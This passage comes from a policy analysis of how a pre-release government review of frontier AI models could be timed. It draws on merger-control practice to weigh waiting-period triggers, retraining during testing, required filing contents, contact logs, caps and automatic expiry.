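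Starting the waiting period at first access to the model looks like the simplest way to keep review from moving into informal talks, but it would change when developers gave access. Officials might prefer to receive documents and the developer's own test results first, and take the model only when they were ready. The rule would also need to specify whose access counted, since OpenAI wants developers to be free to use private testers before the government's review.

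Changing the model during testing causes more trouble. Suppose the developer retrains it on day 20 and the tester has to repeat half the work done so far. The tester then has 50 days of work left and finishes on day 70. Under the complete-file rule, the hold would run from day 40 to day 70, after 40 days of contact. Under the first-access rule, the law would have to specify whether retraining restarted the clock. If it didn't, a developer could submit an early version and release a quite different one on day 30. If every change restarted the clock, the developer might avoid fixing problems the tester found, or withhold the model until it was final.

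In annawang's post, the waiting period could start with the first version, the final one, or any version "sufficiently similar" to what the company eventually uses. The similarity test would fit the technology best, but officials and developers would then have a new question to negotiate in private, namely whether two versions are similar enough. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation, which would raise the same question after release.

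### What safeguards could do

**A fixed list of required contents** would limit arguments about completeness if officials could check each item as present or absent. The list might require working access to the model, a version with reduced safeguards and the developer's own test results. An item such as "all information relevant to catastrophic risk" would recreate the disputes over whether a Form CO is complete. The waiting period could start automatically unless the regulator named a missing item within five working days.

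Such lists tend to grow. In the United States, a new merger form that took effect in February 2025 added about 20 categories of information. The Federal Trade Commission estimated that the form would take an average of 105 hours to complete, up from 37, according to ACT's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026). A court struck down the rule a year later, according to ITIF's *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026). This much paperwork would be a small burden for a large AI developer. It would be a bigger problem if officials couldn't update the list fast enough to cover a newly discovered risk.

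A dated log of contacts, published after release, would let outsiders measure how long talks lasted, though it would not shorten them. It would need the dates of the first contact, the first access to each version and the start of the waiting period. Researchers studying EU mergers have lacked such dates. The log should be easy to keep, and Axios reported that the American framework already calls for detailed records of who has access to a model.

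The law could also cover abandoned models by requiring publication after a fixed period, perhaps a year, whether or not the developer had released the model. Publishing during the talks would be riskier because it could reveal a developer's plans to its rivals.

**A cap on early talks** has been tested most directly in Britain, where the CMA met its 40-day target but chose when the count began. A cap for AI would need a starting event that officials didn't control, such as first access to the model. Officials would also tend to use all the time they had, as the CMA's case teams seem to have done. In the example, a 30-day cap followed by a 30-day hold would fit the 60-day review exactly, but a model that needed only 20 days of testing might still wait 60 days.

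Automatic expiry protects the developer from a slow regulator, as deemed clearance does in EU merger law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's version would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to do its work. An underfunded tester would in effect let every model through. Expiry would also make it riskier for officials to start the clock early, so if they controlled the start, it would probably encourage longer informal talks. It therefore makes most sense when officials don't control the start.

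Letting a case expire could also do more harm than in merger control. A developer can switch off a model it runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it can't recall a model whose files people have already downloaded. ARI's emergency order could cover a dangerous model whose review expired before it was finished, and the government would have to justify the order in court within days. That seems a better way to handle rare emergencies than giving officials unlimited time to review every release.

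ARI's permanent examiners would avoid the problem of a starting date because there would be no routine clock. But ARI also wants development or deployment to halt while the developer and the government dispute whether a safety measure is adequate, and its plan sets no time limit for these disputes. A developer could therefore wait as long as a merging company in pre-notification, but without an equivalent of filing to force a decision.

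### Why some early talks should stay confidential and flexible

A developer that knows its safeguards have a flaw should tell testers as soon as possible, and it's more likely to do so if the conversation is private. Publishing the details before it has fixed the flaw would help attackers. European industry complains about early talks in merger review, but it also wants to keep them for complex mergers.

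Rigid rules could discourage informal talks. If first contact always started a 30-day waiting period, a developer might not contact the regulator until its lawyers were sure the model was ready. Officials might stop asking tentative questions if every question immediately went into a public record. Smaller developers could lose the most, since they are less likely to know what testers expect and would benefit from an informal conversation before committing to a launch date.

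These are good reasons to keep the contents of early talks confidential and to let the two sides discuss a model before any waiting period starts, but they are weaker reasons to conceal how long the talks lasted. A log limited to dates wouldn't help an attacker, although a developer that had met officials twenty times about one model might have to explain why.
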